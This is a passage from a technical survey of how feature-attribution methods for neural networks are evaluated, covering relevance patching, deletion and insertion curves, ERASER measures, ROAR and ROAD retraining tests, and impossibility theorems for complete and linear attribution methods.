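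This version of LRP treats the normalisation factor as a constant, as CP-LRP does. For activation functions, it uses the ratio $f(x)/x$ from the modified gradients of 2017. In models that multiply two activations, it gives each one half of the relevance. It has no rule for attention, so the ordinary gradient passes through the softmax. The results therefore don't show whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP is better.

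Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. They patched the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of neuron blocks, and the residual stream, which is the running sum of everything the layers have added so far. These are some of the correlations with activation patching:

| Model and component | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
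| GPT-2 Small, neuron blocks | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large, neuron blocks | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 Small, attention | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large, attention | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B, residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B, neuron blocks | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention in GPT-2 Small, where both methods did well. Relevance patching's correlations were much lower on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, than on the others.

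An example suggests why holding the normalisation constant helps. Suppose a layer divides a vector by its length, and a patch changes the vector from $(3, 4)$ to $(-3, 4)$. The first entry of the output changes from 0.6 to −0.6, a drop of 1.2. The gradient predicts a drop of only 0.77, because it extrapolates from the rate at which the length initially changes. Holding the length at 5 gives the correct drop, since both vectors have that length. Swapping two names may similarly change an activation's direction more than its length. If a patch changed the length a lot, holding it constant would be a worse approximation.

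Potyka and colleagues proved that only the true gradient gives correct scores for very small changes, but the changes in these experiments were not small. A modified gradient predicted the model's response to them better than the first-order Taylor term of the model's output did. This is good evidence that the layer-wise rules are useful in practice, but not for the root points that are supposed to justify them. The useful modifications are constants and ratios that approximate a layer's response over a larger step.

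The size of the improvement is less certain. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the estimates, and a few large errors can dominate it. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was especially unreliable for the first neuron block, so some of the rise from 0.195 to 0.992 may come from correcting that block.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used relevance patching to find circuits, small sets of components that reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task. They looked for the features in Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits were about as faithful as those found with ten-step Integrated Gradients, which needs several times as much computation.

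Zhang and Wang left relevance patching out of their comparison because it had been used to score components larger than individual heads. It is therefore still unclear whether LRP's modified slopes or a second-order correction would remove more of the error when applied to the same components.

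## Tests that remove features or plant a known answer, and why they disagree

Researchers can rarely make natural swaps in photographs as they can in sentences, so they usually compare attribution maps for images by destroying the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how quickly the prediction degrades. Many published rankings of attribution methods depend on these tests.

### Deletion and insertion curves

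Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the procedure for images:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the top region with random values and record the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted.
3. Replace the next region as well, record the score again, and continue down the ranking.

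The recorded scores form a deletion curve, which falls steeply if the ranking puts the important regions first. Samek and colleagues summarise it as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in the output:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the number of replacements. The result is then averaged over all images. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores features in order of importance, so a good ranking makes its curve rise quickly.

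The running example has only two possible orders:

| Order | Deletion curve | AOPC | Insertion curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 5, 1, 0 | $(0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3$ | 0, 6, 5 |
| $x_2$ first | 5, 6, 0 | $(0 - 1 + 5)/3 = 1.33$ | 0, 1, 5 |

Gradient × input, the Shapley value, occlusion and the z⁺ rule all give $x_1$ the higher score, so all four get the curves in the first row. Giving $x_2$ a positive score doesn't worsen the z⁺ rule's curves, although $x_2$ lowers the output. The curves depend only on the order of the scores, so they can't show how to divide the interaction of −2.

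Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three photo collections. They replaced 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels in each image, about 16% of its area, and repeated the replacement ten times with different random values. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, deconvolution came second, and gradient maps came last. On one collection, the gradient maps did worse than a random order. Later work found that deconvolution's maps hardly depend on which class they are supposed to explain, so a map can evidently do well by marking the conspicuous parts of a photograph. Deconvolution's second place is therefore a reason to be cautious about the test.

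### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. A rationale $R$ is a set of words put forward as the reason for a prediction. If $s(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class, the two measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone}).$$

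A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction needs it, and low sufficiency, because it supports the prediction by itself. (The second name is confusing, since a lower number means that the words are more sufficient.)

Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and a classifier gives it a 95% probability of being positive. If either word alone is enough for a 90% probability, the rationale "superb" has a sufficiency of 0.05, a good score, and a comprehensiveness of at most about 0.05, a bad one. Both scores are correct, because the word is enough for the prediction but not necessary.

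*ERASER* scores an attribution method by taking the top-scoring words as the rationale and averaging the results over several rationale lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. Measuring comprehensiveness then amounts to reading a deletion curve at a few points, and measuring sufficiency amounts to doing the same with an insertion curve.

### Retraining after removal

When removing pixels from a photograph lowers a classifier's score, the pixels may have mattered, or the score may have fallen because the classifier was not trained on images with missing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached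 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, so the first network must have failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three photo collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time.

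Removing the pixels chosen by the standard methods (the gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation) reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every level of removal and on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared attributions over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions over such copies.

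Retraining takes extra computation, and it also means that the network being tested is not the one the attributions describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or the new network may have learned to get the same information from other pixels.

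Their check on artificial data shows how much the two networks can differ. Each example has 16 features, generated as

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $a$ is nonzero for only four features, so only those four contain information about the label. Hooker and colleagues then tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the other 12 features first. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly damaged a linear model, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the four informative features began to disappear. They conclude that retraining correctly exposed the bad ranking.

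But the original model does rely on the 12 "uninformative" features. All 16 features contain the shared noise $\eta$, which is about ten times as strong as the signal. With enough data, the least-squares weights are proportional to

$$a - \frac{a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + 0.01}\,d,$$

and these are generally nonzero even where $a$ is zero. The model uses the 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it. Removing them harms the model because it needs them. In this example, the test without retraining measures what the model uses, and ROAR measures where the information in the data is.

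### Less revealing ways of filling the gaps

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses a problem that retraining also creates. If the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good attribution map marks the object, and ROAR cuts it out. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

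Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ of removed pixels and the damaged image $x'$,

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The last term can offset the second, but only if the mask is hard to recover from the damaged image. If all removed pixels have the same reserved colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the information in the mask's shape.

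Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the gaps so that the mask is hard to detect. This made the rankings of methods more consistent between tests that removed the most important pixels first and tests that removed the least important first. Retraining also made little difference once the gaps were better hidden, so ROAD omits it, which saves up to 99% of the computation and means that the original network is tested again. However, the new pixels have to match their surroundings to hide the gaps, so they may bring back some of the information that the test was supposed to remove.

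Neither method corrects for the way removed pixels are distributed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels that ignore the network altogether. These are the accuracies after retraining on a collection of bird photographs:

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random single pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
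| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a much better explanation than the scattered pixels, although neither contains any information about the network. When the missing pixels are scattered, a network can guess them from their neighbours, but a large hole removes most of those neighbours too.

Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps, which improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. The data processing inequality implies that a blur computed without the network can't add information about it. These improvements alone don't prove the benchmarks wrong, because smoothing a noisy map might better order the information already in it. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because it contains no information about the network. Mask roughness also accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation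 in accuracy across unblurred methods.

This bias may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Song and colleagues recommend publishing the roughness of the maps alongside ROAR results, but they don't advise against using ROAR.

### Controlling how much text remains

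Some tests used on language models reward a method simply for giving high scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this flaw in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that avoid a sharp cut between important and unimportant words. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, between 0 and 1, and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Soft-NC deletes each word with that probability and checks whether the output changes. A useless method that gives every word a score of 0.99 does well on both, because Soft-NS then keeps almost all of the text and Soft-NC deletes almost all of it.

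Huang and Chan correct this by making every method keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the words. They raise all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have an average of 0.8. To compare them with another method at $\pi = 0.5$, we need $\alpha \approx 3.3$, which turns them into about 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31. Repeating the test for values of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 gives a curve for each method.

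The transformation preserves the order of the scores but changes their spacing, so the test no longer applies to the scores a user would see. The test also deletes words by setting their internal representations to zero, which may never have occurred in training.

Huang and Chan also run the test in two ways, with attention weights recomputed for the damaged text and with the weights fixed at their original values. Fixing the weights leaves out how attention shifts when a word disappears, much as CP-LRP does. On Llama and Mistral models, Huang and Chan's own gradient-based method did well on the corrected Soft-NC, but no method dominated on the corrected Soft-NS.

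### Optimising the curves directly

If deletion and insertion curves measured faithfulness, the best explanation would be whatever map gives the best curves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) applies this idea in a method called Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce maps for a fixed classifier. During training, Ra-NEM keeps the top $k$ pixels of an image for a randomly chosen $k$, replaces the rest, and adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's score for its original prediction. The average of this score over all $k$ is the area under the insertion curve.

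The faithfulness score was the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, measured on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. Ra-NEM, a network that predicts maps and is designed to do well on this score, averaged 0.494. RISE, which blanks out random parts of each image and records the effect, averaged 0.422, Integrated Gradients 0.374 and the plain gradient 0.294. Ra-NEM was best on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE was best.

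A method is likely to do well on the measure it was built to optimise. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, therefore consider a comparison biased if it uses a robustness measure that one of the methods optimises. Møller and colleagues report other tests of Ra-NEM for this reason. Its maps were the least sensitive to noise in the image, and they changed almost completely when the classifier's weights were randomised. Blacking out the top 16.8% of pixels ranked by Ra-NEM was enough on average to change ResNet-50's prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. This last test is a form of deletion, so it adds little independent support.

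Møller and colleagues present the curves as a sensible goal for anyone who already accepts them as a measure of faithfulness. They acknowledge that the results depend on how the test replaces removed pixels. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blurred pixels, although it stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients with both. They used three kinds of damage in training to avoid tuning the maps to just one.

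A single ranking can't always be best at every point of the curve. Take the model $2a + 3bc$ with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. If we keep only one feature, the best choice is $a$, which gives an output of 2. If we keep two, the best choice is $b$ and $c$, which give 3, while any pair that includes $a$ gives 2. The best pair leaves out the best single feature, so no ranking can be best for both one feature and two. Møller and colleagues use the term "monotonicity" for the assumption that this never happens, and they concede that the assumption is arguably unrealistic for many models.

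A method can also score well for reasons other than its optimisation. Kavak and Wachinger discuss a version of Integrated Gradients that uses predictors to steer its path from baseline to input. The predictors are trained on the same insertion and deletion score used to test the method. With the steering switched off, the method kept 96% to 99% of its best score. Most of the benefit came from averaging over many paths.

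### Planting the answer

Some researchers plant the answer in the training data so that they can know which features a model uses without removing any. The DNA test of DeepLIFT and CLEVR-XAI both do this.

A network trained on such data may still use features that the designers did not intend. This can happen with the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues, as a two-feature version shows. Let $x_1$ be a signal plus noise and $x_2$ the same noise alone. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. The planted answer is $x_1$, because only $x_1$ contains information about the signal. An attribution method that highlighted only $x_1$ would pass the test but misdescribe the model, which needs both features.

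A stricter design plants the answer in the model itself, as Carmichael and Scheirer did with their additive models. The model's formula then shows which features have no influence and, where there are no interactions, exactly how much each feature contributes. It does not determine how to divide credit for an interaction among the features. A planted answer is therefore most useful when all reasonable divisions agree, as in the DNA test, where they all give both patterns some credit.

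The known answer can also come from physics. For the Lorenz-63 system, Higgs and colleagues computed reference explanations from the governing equations, without using the network. They built separate references for methods that measure sensitivity, methods with a built-in baseline, and methods whose baseline the user chooses. Their network had three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons and was trained on a simulated run of 200,000 steps. It forecast the state 25 steps ahead, and they evaluated the explanations at 4,000 states from a separate run.

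They conclude that the families of methods measure different things and do not approximate one true explanation. Comparing them all with a single reference would have made some look wrong only because they measure something else. But the references describe the physics, so a mismatch can come from the network or from the attribution method. The network is clearly the cause only for the plain gradient.

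We don't know how far results from planted tests apply to ordinary models. These tests tend to use small networks, few features and simple rules, and rankings of methods change even between ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. Møller and colleagues found that RISE came first on VGG16 but did poorly on two newer networks. If a method misses a necessary feature in a simple network, we have little reason to trust it on a complicated one, but finding the feature doesn't guarantee that it will work on both. In CLEVR-XAI, for example, the z⁺ rule located the right objects but still gave the same map for different answers.

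### Why the verdicts differ

The proof by Shanklin and colleagues that standard measures can contradict each other uses a single model of four features, which outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three sets of scores and use the two top-scoring features as the rationale:

| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
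|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each set of scores ranks first on one of the three measures. The first set matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity for such removals is zero, but it ranks last on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Features 1 and 2 do almost nothing by themselves, and the model outputs only 1 when no other features are present. That low output makes them a poor rationale by sufficiency. It also makes features 3 and 4 look indispensable by comprehensiveness, because removing those two leaves only 1 and 2.

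Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight measures from the three choices that define each of them. Six of the eight are these:

| Measure | Which inputs it compares with the original | What it counts as a good result | How it combines the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | any changes the user chooses | the scores predict the change in output | mean squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features at baseline, all of one size | sets with higher scores cause larger drops | correlation |
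| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | the output falls | one comparison |
| AOPC | the input without its top 1, 2, 3, … regions | the output falls | average |
| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | the output stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion curve | the top 1, 2, 3, … features alone | the output is high | average |

AOPC and comprehensiveness score each comparison the same way and differ only in the inputs they compare. ROAR doesn't fit this scheme because it retrains the model, and the scheme requires the model to stay the same.

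Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most of these disagreements aren't measurement errors. "These words matter" can mean that the prediction needs them or that they suffice for it, and an attribution method doesn't specify which, so better measurement wouldn't reconcile the two readings. But ROAD made rankings more consistent just by hiding the gaps left by removed features, which suggests that some of the earlier disagreement was measurement error caused by those gaps.

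Their example of a rejected loan application shows why the choice matters in practice. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. A past late payment adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value divides the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice giving the two largest reasons would list the late payment and the inquiries. But correcting the credit history alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the bank had recorded the applicant's use of credit incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting it twice, while giving it in full to both features shows the applicant what to correct, so the choice has to depend on the purpose of the notice.

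### A limit on complete and linear methods

Attribution scores cannot reliably answer some questions, whichever test someone uses. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Completeness must hold for every model, input and baseline. If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, completeness uses their average output. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

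The theorem concerns using the scores to infer how the model would respond to a change in a feature. If the class of possible models is even mildly rich, we cannot conclude that these inferences are better than random guessing unless we make strong additional assumptions about the data or the training algorithm.

Two functions of one feature show how this can happen:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 4x - 6\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

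Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But at the input, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $g$ has a slope of −2. If a user who sees only the score is asked whether raising $x$ slightly would raise the output, and says "yes" with probability $p$, the answer is right with probability $p$ for $f$ and $1 - p$ for $g$. When both models are equally plausible, the user is right half the time, whatever $p$ is. The same problem arises with many features if the method is also linear. Adding the same functions of other features to $f$ and $g$ gives those features the same scores in both models, so the full list of scores is identical.

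The theorem would not apply if all possible models were linear, because $g$ would be excluded and the score would give the slope. Knowledge about the training could also make functions like $g$ unlikely. The theorem shows only that the two properties don't rule out guessing, not that users of SHAP or Integrated Gradients are always guessing. Both methods also satisfy all three of Deng and colleagues' principles for dividing Taylor terms, so those principles don't rule out guessing either.

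*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies the result to recourse, which means advising people what to change to get a different decision, and to finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. A bank that used Shapley values to tell applicants whether to raise or lower a number would need separate evidence that the advice was right.

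The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient distinguishes $f$ from $g$, but it is reliable only for small changes. A deletion test would not distinguish them, since both functions go from 1 to 0 when the feature is removed. The user would have to run the model on the change in question, which is easy for one change to one feature but not for every combination of thousands of pixels.

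*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair of features. The proof checker Lean has verified the core argument. If two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce equally good models that rely on them to different degrees. One model may rely more on the first feature and another on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the pair unranked. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so retraining tests such as ROAR may score an accurate map of one network by the behaviour of another that learned to rely on different pixels.
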